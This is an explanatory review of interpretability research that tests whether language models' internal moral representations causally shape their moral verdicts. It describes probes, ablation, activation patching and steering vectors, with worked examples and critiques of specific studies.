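# Causal tests of whether internal moral representations drive language models' verdicts

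## What it takes to show that a model uses moral information

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce moral judgments when prompted. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may prefer to complete with "justified" rather than "wrong". Researchers can read much moral information from a model's internal states while it processes such a sentence, including whether the act is harmful, which moral concern it touches, and how sympathetically the text describes it. It is harder to tell whether the model uses any of this information to form its judgment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour, test this mainly by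 changing something inside the model and checking whether the judgment changes too.

### From tokens to a verdict

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers; Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, has 34. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which transform the vector at each token separately. Heads and neurons do not overwrite the vector. They add to it:

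state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + output of the heads + output of the neurons

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a token's state at any depth is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream. Later layers take their input from it, and the model computes its next word from the total at the last token.

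A direction is a vector in the space of these states. If harmfulness, for example, always shifts the state along the same direction, a researcher can measure it by projecting the state onto that direction, and raise or lower it by adding or subtracting the vector. Much research on moral representations assumes that models store concepts this way. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples.

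In its last step the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The model's verdict is its moral judgment or choice, and the usual way to put a number on it is to compare two answer words:

logit gap = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

A positive gap means the model leans towards "Yes". Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Decoded but Unused*, used this measure on a hundred moral dilemmas. They described each event once in sympathetic terms and once in condemning terms, then subtracted the condemning version's gap from the sympathetic version's. The difference is how far the framing alone moves the verdict.

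*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) favors the logit difference over probability because the effects of most internal changes add up in logits, whereas probability is exponential in them. If we count only the two answer words, raising the logit gap in favor of "Yes" from 0 to 2 lifts the share of "Yes" from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 6 to 8 lifts the share from 99.8% to just under 100%. The internal change is equally large in both cases, but the second would barely be visible on a chart of probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the answer. A drawback is that the gap can change a lot without changing the model's answer, which is still "Yes" if the gap falls from 8 to 6.

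### Decodable but inert: a two-number example

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the internal state. They collect states h from sentences with known labels, such as harmful and harmless acts, and fit weights W and an offset b so that the prediction

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

matches the labels, where g turns the raw score into class probabilities. If the probe does well on new sentences, the property is decodable. Nothing in this procedure touches the model's output.

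A probe can perfectly decode a moral label that has no effect on the model's verdict. Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, (h₁, h₂), and its verdict is 2 × h₁. The moral label is stored in h₂, which is 1 for every harmful act and 0 for every harmless one, and the label has no influence on h₁. A probe on h₂ then classifies every act correctly. But if a harmful act has the state (2, 1), its verdict is 4, and adding 5 to h₂ changes the state to (2, 6) while leaving the verdict at 4.

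In a real model many layers may lie between the state and the answer, and they are not linear. Suppose that a neuron in a later layer reads h₂, stays at zero until h₂ passes a threshold θ, and subtracts the excess from h₁. The verdict becomes

2 × (h₁ − max(0, h₂ − θ))

With a threshold of 3, the neuron doesn't fire for harmful or harmless acts, since h₂ never exceeds 1. Adding 5 to an h₂ of 1 makes the neuron fire with a value of 6 − 3 = 3, which lowers h₁ from 2 to −1 and the verdict from 4 to −2, changing "Yes" to "No". With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron fires for every harmful act, so the label lowers the verdict in ordinary use as well. A state that has no effect on the verdict in the simple formula can therefore affect it through a later neuron, and a large change to that state may have a different kind of effect than a small one.

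### Four ways to intervene

Ablation removes a component or a direction, or replaces it with its average, to see whether the verdict needs it. To remove a direction w, researchers subtract the part of the state that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Barez and colleagues turn the outcome into a score:

necessity = 1 − (average performance after ablation / average performance before)

Performance here can be any number that captures the behaviour, such as the logit gap. A score of 0 means that the behaviour survived intact, and a score of 1 means that it vanished. Konrad and colleagues replace the output of an attention head with its average over the data set, because setting the output to zero leaves the residual stream with an abnormal size, which may itself cause the damage. A negative result does not rule out that the model uses the information, because ablating one copy changes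 nothing if the model holds a second copy or has another route to the same answer.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and stores its states, runs it on a corrupted prompt that leads to a different answer, and then repeats the corrupted run with one stored state put in place. Konrad and colleagues measure the recovery as

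R = (patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap)

With a clean gap of 6, a corrupted gap of −2 and a patched gap of 4, R is 6/8, or 0.75, which means that patching a single state restored three quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted gaps. If those two gaps are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and R can take almost any value, so Konrad and colleagues keep only pairs whose gaps differ by at least 2 logits.

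Patching a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the verdict. Patching a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary for the verdict. *How to use and interpret activation patching* stresses that the two tests are not symmetric. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough to produce the verdict, restoring one head repairs the verdict, but corrupting one has no effect. If the verdict requires both heads, corrupting one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it.

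An interchange intervention is a patch with a prediction attached. The researcher first writes down a causal model of the decision, for instance "condemn the act if it harms someone who did not consent", and picks out the part X of the network's state that ought to carry one of its variables. Then the researcher runs the network on a base input, with X set to the value it takes on a source input:

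output = network(base), with X ← value of X in network(source)

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) works through a tiny network that computes "A and B". The network adds two hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. It is right on all four combinations of inputs. If the first hidden number stands for A, then replacing its value on the base input (false, true) with its value from (true, true) should make the network answer "true", because A and B would both count as true. But the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false".

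So the hypothesis about the hidden numbers is wrong, even though the network's behaviour is flawless. The network does represent A and B separately, but along axes rotated 20 degrees from its two hidden numbers. When Geiger and colleagues rotate the state to match, every swap gives the predicted answer. (Their method, distributed alignment search, learns such rotations from data.) A failed swap may therefore mean only that the researcher tested the wrong axes.

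Steering adds a direction v to the state while the model runs:

h̃ = h + αv

Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a number α, to the model's internal state. A common choice for v is the average state over sentences that have the property minus the average over sentences that lack it (the difference in means). If the verdict shifts as expected, the direction is sufficient to move it, but only in a modest sense, because the rest of the model is still running. Barez and colleagues also define a strict sense, in which the researcher replaces everything outside the component with reference values and checks how much of the behaviour the component preserves alone. The added vector may also be much larger than any variation that ordinary text produces, so careful studies report the perturbation ratio (the size of the added vector divided by the typical size of the state) and repeat the experiment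 with random directions.

The two-number model shows how the tools can give different results. The table gives the verdict on the harmful act with state (2, 1) in each version of the model. It assumes equal numbers of harmful and harmless acts, so h₂ averages 0.5.

| Intervention | No later neuron | Neuron with threshold 3 | Neuron with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Ablation: set h₂ to its average, 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
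| Patching: take h₂ from a harmless act, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Steering: add 5 to h₂ | 4 | −2 | −7 |

A probe on h₂ has perfect accuracy in all three columns. With a threshold of 3, the moral label never changes the model's output on a real input. Ablation and patching reveal this because they keep h₂ within the range that real inputs produce. Steering alone would suggest that both models with a neuron use the label.

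### Why decoding is weak evidence

Doubts about probes are older than the study of moral representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy reflects the model and how much the probe has simply learned by itself. They worked with ELMo, an earlier language model, and with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have no linguistic content, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined

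selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, was slightly more accurate on the real tags (97.3%) but did almost as well on the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Linear probes tagged slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

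Control tasks also have a weakness. They assume that the representation can't help a probe predict random labels, which may not hold. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied a control task to a probe that works by prompting the model, and the probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption about random labels.

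The method is still in use, with controls designed for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when patched. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis outperformed the shuffled-label control. The average margin in AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For moral data, the obvious shortcut is vocabulary, since descriptions of harmful acts tend to contain words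 such as "kill" and "steal".

Identifying moral content from individual neurons has a related problem. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined which neurons were active on ethical dilemmas, using descriptions of what each neuron responds to. On the Prisoner's Dilemma, neurons with gaming descriptions ranked highest, and the first neuron with an ethics label ranked much lower. Even a high-ranking ethics label would be ambiguous, because the scores pool tokens from the prompt and the model's reply, so the neuron may have responded to moral words that the model itself had just produced.

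All of these controls concern what a state contains. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by deleting it from BERT's internal state and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. The properties were grammatical categories and the names of people, places and the like. To delete a property, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it had found, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

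| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction, intact (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's grammatical role) | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
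| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage that removal caused. Erasing dependency labels took 738 directions, but erasing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so most of the drop in performance may have little to do with grammar. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the deleted labels and retrained the later layers. Performance recovered fully for four of the six properties and almost fully for fine parts of speech, but only to 73.78% for dependency labels.

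Information that appears unused in one test may still be used elsewhere in the model. The figures above come from words that BERT could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as its training does, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.27%. They suggest that earlier layers may already have processed the phrase boundaries. A claim that a model doesn't use moral information should likewise be limited to the state, layer and kind of prompt tested, because redundant copies elsewhere could still affect the model's verdicts.

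### Why a causal effect is incomplete evidence

An intervention can move the verdict even if the model doesn't use the harm information it encodes. Suppose that, in the two-number model without the later neuron, the data set describes harmful acts in harsher wording than harmless ones, and harsh wording lowers h₁ by 1. The difference in means between harmful and harmless acts is then (−1, 1). A researcher who labels this vector "harm" and adds it to the state will see the verdict fall by 2 every time. The whole effect comes from the part of the vector that reflects wording, while the part that encodes harm still does nothing.

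Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, describe how this happens with real moral vectors. A common way to build one is to record the model's states under an instruction to apply, say, Kantian ethics, and subtract its states under a neutral instruction. The Kantian instruction differs from the neutral one both in asking for an ethical framework and in specifying Kant's. The vector contains the sum of both differences, though it is labeled only as Kantian. Philosophers of causation call this kind of intervention "fat-handed" because it changes another influence on the outcome along with the intended one. Comparing the vector with random ones cannot expose the problem, since a random vector contains neither difference. Xu and Sun instead compare it with a vector built the same way for a rival framework.

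What such comparisons measure is specificity, the degree to which an intervention moves its named target more than related targets. Barez and colleagues define it as

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and the control behaviours

If an intervention moves moral verdicts by 3 logits and verdicts about manners and prudence by 3 logits each, its specificity is 3/9, or a third, which is the score of any intervention that affects all three equally. But the score depends on the controls. If the only controls are questions about geography, which the same intervention doesn't affect, its specificity is 1.

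Liga and colleagues point out that the prompt about the stolen medicine concerns a moral matter, requires a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". An attention head that affects the answer could be responding to any of these properties. The usual control, comparison with neutral prompts, can't distinguish among them. Separating them requires prompts that call for a judgment by some other standard, and prompts without the word "morally".

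### Three positions

Some researchers conclude that moral directions drive verdicts. Their evidence includes *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), in which steering along a direction that separates rule-based from consequence-based questions shifted the model's judgments. Konrad and colleagues argue that a model can contain moral information without using it. In the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has learned only to predict text, a probe distinguished sympathetic from condemning framing with 92% accuracy, but the framing had no measurable effect on the verdict. Liga and colleagues hold that verdicts come from a general evaluation of good and bad, because in all 14 models they tested, the attention heads that shifted moral answers also shifted judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence.

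## The case that moral directions drive answers to moral questionnaires

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have separate directions for separate moral concerns, and that the models' moral answers depend on those directions. They argue against "moral mimicry", the possibility that a model gives human-like moral answers only by matching phrases from its training text. If they are right, adding the direction for one concern to a model's internal state should change its answers about that concern, and adding more of it should change them more. They tested this prediction in 14 models, using a questionnaire that psychologists designed for people.

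### Five moral foundations and two questionnaires

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, divides moral concerns into five foundations. Care is about suffering and protecting the vulnerable, fairness about justice and cheating, loyalty about the group and its betrayal, authority about respect for leaders and traditions, and sanctity about purity and disgust. The theory classifies care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and the other three as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Some versions add liberty as a sixth foundation.

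A rival account, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, reduces all moral judgment to perceptions of harm. If a model worked that way, the vectors for the five foundations would all be estimates of the same harm direction, and adding any one of them would shift answers about all five foundations.

Psychologists measure the foundations with questionnaires. The MFQ-30 has six items for each foundation. Half the items ask how relevant a consideration is to moral judgment, and half ask how far the respondent agrees with a statement. Each item is scored from 1 to 6, so the total for each foundation ranges from 6 to 36. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compares models with 1,282 Norwegians, who averaged 26.7 on care, 27.0 on fairness, 21.6 on loyalty, 22.0 on authority and 20.0 on purity (the questionnaire's name for sanctity). The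 revised MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Yu and colleagues used the MFQ-2 with a five-point scale and averaged its two fairness scores into one.

In both studies, the model does not have to write an answer. The researchers take the logits of the digits on the scale, ignore every other word, convert the logits into probabilities p(t), and compute an expected rating:

rating = Σ t × p(t)

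If a model gives the digits 1 to 5 probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, its rating is the probability-weighted average, 3.7. This measure picks up shifts that are too small to change the model's preferred digit. But it can make a model's scores look human even when its answers don't depend on the items. A model that spreads its probability evenly over six digits scores 3.5 on every item of the MFQ-30, or 21 per foundation. That is close to the Norwegian averages for loyalty, authority and purity.

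To guard against this, Andersen and Dichas required each model to pass both of the questionnaire's attention checks with a probability of at least 92.2%, the share of the Norwegians who passed both. Three of their six models qualified. One, Qwen3-8B, passed with a probability of 99%, but this fell to 30% when Andersen and Dichas reversed the numbering of the scale, which suggests that the model was responding partly to the digits and not to what they stood for.

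### From short scenes to a steering vector

Yu and colleagues built their vectors from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of one-sentence scenes that each illustrate one foundation. In one care scene, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. The researchers had GPT-5 mini write more scenes in the same style, which brought the total to between 216 and 242 per foundation, plus 216 about social norms. Human experts reviewed the new scenes, and in a separate check, 39 people rated them about as wrong as the originals (3.31 versus 3.45 on a five-point scale).

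The social-norm scenes are the control. They concern conventions and not morality, a distinction that Yu and colleagues take from developmental psychology. The researchers ran every scene through the model and recorded the residual stream at the last token. At each layer, the care vector is a difference in means:

v(care) = average state over care scenes − average state over social-norm scenes

They then scaled it to a length of 1, and did the same for the other foundations. The subtraction removes much of what the two sets share, such as their format and the presence of someone observing another person's conduct. The sets also have similar average lengths, from 12 to 15 words. Sentiment scores based on word lists showed no shared negative tone, since the loyalty scenes scored higher than the social-norm scenes and the authority scenes scored lower. But word lists don't measure whether a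 mildly worded act is bad, so this result does not rule out the rival explanation that the vectors carry a general evaluation of good and bad.

To steer a model, Yu and colleagues added a vector at one layer, at the last token of the questionnaire prompt:

h̃ = h + ρ r̄ v

Here r̄ is the average length of the state at that layer, which they measured on 10,000 web documents, and ρ is the perturbation ratio. With a ρ of 0.10, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical state. They used ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in both directions, along with zero, and fitted a line through the seven resulting scores:

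change in rating ≈ k × ρ

If the slope k is positive, adding the vector raises the score for its foundation and subtracting the vector lowers it.

### How steering changed the ratings

The 14 models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, at least one layer gave a positive and nearly linear response (R² of at least 0.9). The two exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The vectors came from scenes about strangers' conduct, and Yu and colleagues did not refit them to the questionnaire. This is the main strength of their case, because a vector that captured only the wording of the scenes would be unlikely to change answers to such different items.

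Instruction tuning raised the overall slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but lowered it in the Qwen models. At a ρ of 0.20, a slope of 2.62 means the rating rises by about half a point on the five-point scale, while a slope of 0.13 means it rises by less than 0.03.

Yu and colleagues also projected Reddit posts onto the vectors to test whether posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored higher than non-moral posts. Instruction tuning generally improved this separation in Llama and Mistral and reduced it or left it about the same in Qwen2.5. One would expect the slopes and the separation to change together like this if the models use these representations to answer the questionnaire. But base models are not trained to answer questionnaires, so a small slope in a base model may mean only that its ratings are unresponsive in general. The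 separation was also modest. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the median across the base models at the best layer ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority.

Some foundations were much easier to steer than others. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, each added unit of a foundation's vector raised that foundation's score by 0.239 points for care, 0.191 for fairness and 0.187 for sanctity, but only 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. Yu and colleagues call this resistance to steering "alignment inertia". They suggest that instruction tuning makes obedience and helpfulness part of what the model represents as normal, so subtracting the social-norm scenes removes much of what would otherwise distinguish authority and loyalty.

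Steering changed the ratings without causing the models to break down. Yu and colleagues gave 11 steered models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and none lost more than 2.25 percentage points at ratios up to 0.20. This is weak evidence for one model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, because it scored 26% before any steering, about what guessing among four options would give.

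They then repeated the experiment with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. A sparse autoencoder approximates an internal state as a weighted sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is meant to capture something narrower and easier to interpret than a difference in means. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues picked the ten features whose directions were closest to that of the foundation's vector, added those directions and rescaled the sum to length 1. In 17 of 20 cases across four models, steering with this sum had at least as large an effect as steering with the original vector. They conclude that instruction tuning partly obscures the signals for authority and loyalty but doesn't erase them.

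The SAE result is not fully independent of the first, because the researchers chose the features for their similarity to the original vector. Some are only loosely connected to morality. GPT-5.1 proposed the features' descriptions and moral foundations, and five people checked them. The care features cover graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and, in Qwen2.5-7B, descriptions of low-calorie, nutritious food. Two of Llama's authority features respond to polite, expert-style explanations and to mentions of assistants. Steering with features lowered the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by about 3.4 points at a ratio of 0.20, against 0.6 or less with the original vector, so part of the larger effect may come from broader disruption of the model.

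### Choosing the layer by its response

Yu and colleagues steered at every layer and reported, for each foundation, the layer with the steepest slope among those with a good linear fit. This gave them many chances to find an effect for each combination of model and foundation (Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers), and they used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and to measure the effect.

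Requiring a linear response is a limited safeguard, because a model's logits change smoothly with its internal state and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. Even a random vector might produce a clean line at many layers, sloping upward at some and downward at others, and the procedure would select the layer with the steepest upward slope. Requiring statistical significance does not help, because the ratings contain no random noise and running the test again would give the same seven points.

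The size of the slope is more informative, but we can't interpret it without knowing how large a slope random vectors of the same length produce under the same procedure. Yu and colleagues do not report this. They use a random baseline only to show that SAE features align with the moral vectors more closely than expected by chance.

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, chose their layer without looking at the effect of steering. They worked with Llama 3.1 and had Gemini 3 Pro write pairs of sentences that begin the same way and end in a virtue or a vice. One pair begins at an animal shelter, where the speaker either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy. A probe trained to distinguish ten classes (virtue and vice for each foundation) did best at layer 17, with 65.6% accuracy. Hu and colleagues computed their vectors at that layer:

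v = average state over virtue endings − average state over vice endings

They then let the steered model continue neutral openings. GPT-5 classified over 85% of the continuations as virtuous when they added twice the vector, and fewer than 20% when they subtracted the same amount. After an opening about an injured bird that had fallen from a tree, the unsteered model wrote that it was a sign that something was wrong. With the care vector, the model wrote that a little girl gently picked the bird up to help.

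This result extends the case from ratings to free text, using a layer chosen on separate grounds. It is weaker evidence that the individual foundations matter. Each vector was built as the difference between good and bad conduct, and GPT-5 judged whether a continuation was virtuous, not whether it was about care or loyalty. A single good-or-bad direction could therefore have produced the same percentages.

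Hu and colleagues also tested whether the representations depend on one language. They trained probes on English sentences and tested them on Chinese ones, and vice versa. Probes for the vice side of sanctity transferred well in both directions. For care, probes trained on Chinese and tested on English did better than those trained on English and tested on Chinese, by about 28 percentage points. For the virtue side of sanctity, the probes trained on English did better, by about 30 points. Probes for the vice sides of fairness and authority and for the virtue side of loyalty transferred poorly in both directions.

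Successful transfer makes it less likely that a probe has learned only the vocabulary of one language. Hu and colleagues attribute the asymmetries to cultural differences, such as the breadth of the Confucian concept of *ren*, or benevolence. But they built the two sets of sentences from separate English and Chinese dictionaries of moral words, so differences between the dictionaries could also explain the asymmetries.

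### Does a vector raise agreement with every item?

A care vector could raise the care score by making the model give higher ratings to everything. Scoring all five foundations under each vector would test this, but Yu and colleagues report only the score for the foundation that matches the vector. Their results therefore do not show whether the care vector also raises the loyalty or authority scores, and readers cannot calculate its specificity from them.

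Their own measurements suggest that some vectors would affect several foundations. When they projected Reddit posts onto vectors that contrast two foundations, posts about loyalty and posts about authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart, depending on the model. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the distance was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. It may therefore be difficult to steer loyalty without also steering authority, or the reverse.

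Andersen and Dichas did score every foundation. They built a vector from one pair of Norwegian sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal, and multiplied it by 5 before adding it to or subtracting it from the states at layer 15. These are the scores for Google's Gemma 4-E4B, one of the models that passed the attention check:

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
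|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Loyalty vector added | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Loyalty vector subtracted | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

When Andersen and Dichas added the vector, loyalty rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by more than 8, purity rose by 5.9, and care and fairness fell. The five scores moved closer together, and the same happened when they subtracted the vector, so the rise in loyalty alone does not show that the experiment succeeded. In the two Qwen3 models, adding the vector left all five scores within 0.13 points of one another.

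Prompts did much better than the vector. Andersen and Dichas told the models to answer as someone with individualizing values and then as someone with binding values. They added the rise in the two individualizing foundations under the first persona to the rise in the three binding foundations under the second. The total was between 20 and 33 points for the models that passed the attention check. The models can therefore answer the two groups of items differently, so the problem is with the vector.

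The failure does not directly apply to the results of Yu and colleagues, who averaged over about 200 scenes per foundation, searched all layers and scaled the strength to each model. Andersen and Dichas used one pair of sentences and one layer, and chose the strength by trials on a model that later failed the attention check. Flattening also can't explain the results of Yu and colleagues, because it would raise a low score whether the vector was added or subtracted, and their scores rose in one direction and fell in the other. A general push towards higher ratings would still fit that pattern.

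The best reply to this objection is a further experiment by Yu and colleagues. They subtracted the average state over authority scenes from the average over care scenes, which removes whatever the two have in common, including any shared tendency to raise ratings. They chose the layer at which the resulting vector most increased the care score relative to the authority score on the MFQ-2. They then applied the vector at that layer while the models took two other tests, a 21-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and a single question about political views.

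Based on earlier research on people, a shift from authority towards care should raise scores for universalism, benevolence and self-transcendence, the broader category that contains them in Schwartz's scheme. It should lower scores for tradition, conformity and the broader category of conservation. Yu and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating over all the items before computing the scores, so agreeing more with every item by the same amount would leave the scores unchanged. Across the 14 models, 64 of the 84 scores (76%) moved in the predicted direction, and in eight models all six did.

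The 84 cases are not independent, though. The self-transcendence score is the average of the universalism and benevolence scores, so it adds little independent evidence. Predictions for the same model also tend to succeed or fail together, and all six failed for the base version of Mistral-7B. The count also gives large and small shifts the same weight. The conformity slope of −1.205 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the benevolence slope of +0.001 in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B each count as one success.

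The vector was expected to make the models describe their politics as more liberal, but only four of the 14 did, and three of the four Llama models moved slightly towards conservative. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in a single question and to training that discourages models from taking political positions.

Subtracting the average also fails to remove an effect that is stronger on some items than on others. If steering only favours lower digits, an item that the model rates 6 with near certainty will barely move, while an item whose probability is spread over several digits may drop from 4 to 3. After subtracting the average, the first item appears to have risen by half a point and the second to have fallen by half a point. If a model endorses benevolence firmly and tradition hesitantly, this would look like the predicted shift in values. Choosing the layer by the gap between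 care and authority would not rule this out, because the same effect could widen that gap. Running the test with the scale reversed would help to distinguish a preference for lower digits from a shift in values.

The transfer experiment thus gives more support to a broad axis from authority to care in a little over half of the models than to five foundations that can each be steered separately.

Hu and colleagues applied their ten-class probe to the steered states to look for side effects inside the model. The care vector raised the probability of care-virtue by 0.113 and lowered that of care-vice by 0.118, and the sanctity vector had a larger effect on its own classes (+0.313 and −0.188). But the fairness and loyalty vectors also raised the probability of authority-virtue, and all five vectors lowered that of sanctity-vice. Hu and colleagues interpret these side effects as links between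 moral concepts, but they could also arise if every vector contained a component of general goodness.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether moral directions are necessary for a model's output. It used pairs of moral and matched neutral sentences to derive a direction for each of six foundations (the usual five plus liberty) in OLMo-2 7B, a base model, then removed one direction at a time and measured how the model's continuations of 48 prompts changed. Removing a foundation's direction harmed continuations about that foundation more than the others, and the gap grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. Adding a direction had the opposite effect, with a gap that rose from 0.08 at a strength of 1 to 3.59 at a strength of 20.

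This experiment compares each foundation with the others, which Yu and colleagues did not do, and it found distinct effects for the foundations even though their directions overlap. At one layer of the same model, directions computed as differences in means had an average cosine similarity of 0.41, so adding one unit of a foundation's direction also adds, on average, 0.41 units along each of the others. But Reblitz-Richardson calls the checks "preliminary" and "uncontrolled", because they include no random directions for comparison, and notes that the largest steering effects came at strengths outside the model's normal range.

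## The case that moral directions drive dilemma verdicts and choices

If moral directions drive verdicts, steering should change what a model concludes about particular cases, not only how it rates loyalty or fairness in general. Some experiments test this by asking the model for a judgment, such as whether an act is acceptable. Others have it play a person in a situation and choose what to do, such as how much money to give away. Results from one kind of experiment may not hold for the other, because a model could call an act unacceptable and still choose it while playing a role.

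Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt with Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The method shifts the model's internal states towards those produced by one prompt and away from those produced by another, so that its answers to dilemmas will follow a chosen school of ethics. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus sorted the free-text answers into eight schools, and Tlaie reports that the steering worked reliably. But this measure is noisy, because even without steering, repeated answers to the same question often fell into different schools, and consistency was below 60% for every model tested. Most later experiments avoid this noise by measuring the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Xu and Sun have since found that vectors for rival ethical theories are interchangeable.

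### Rules, consequences and stated judgments

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi studied stated judgments. Each item describes an everyday scenario and asks whether an action is acceptable. The rule-framed question mentions a norm ("Given the social rule that..."), while the consequence-framed question asks for a judgment "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Within each framing, the correct answer is "acceptable" for half of the items (permissive) and "unacceptable" for the other half (prohibitive), so the design has four equal cells. Shi measured the verdict as the logit gap between words such as "acceptable" and "yes" and words such as "unacceptable" and "no".

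Shi trained one linear probe to recognise the framing and another to recognise the correct answer, and used each probe's weights as a direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, an item's position along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with its framing and 0.03 with its correct answer. Its position along the answer direction correlated at 0.86 with the answer and 0.02 with the framing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. Shi concludes that the models do not place framing and judgment on a single scale of strictness.

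The two directions are nearly independent largely because of the design. Framing and correct answer are unrelated in the data, so information about one doesn't help a probe predict the other. The correlations also come from the 720 items on which Shi trained the probes. With 3,584 numbers in each state, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 720 items. Both probes also classified all 240 held-out items correctly, but a classifier that only counted words did the same for framing, because the two kinds of question use different stock phrases.

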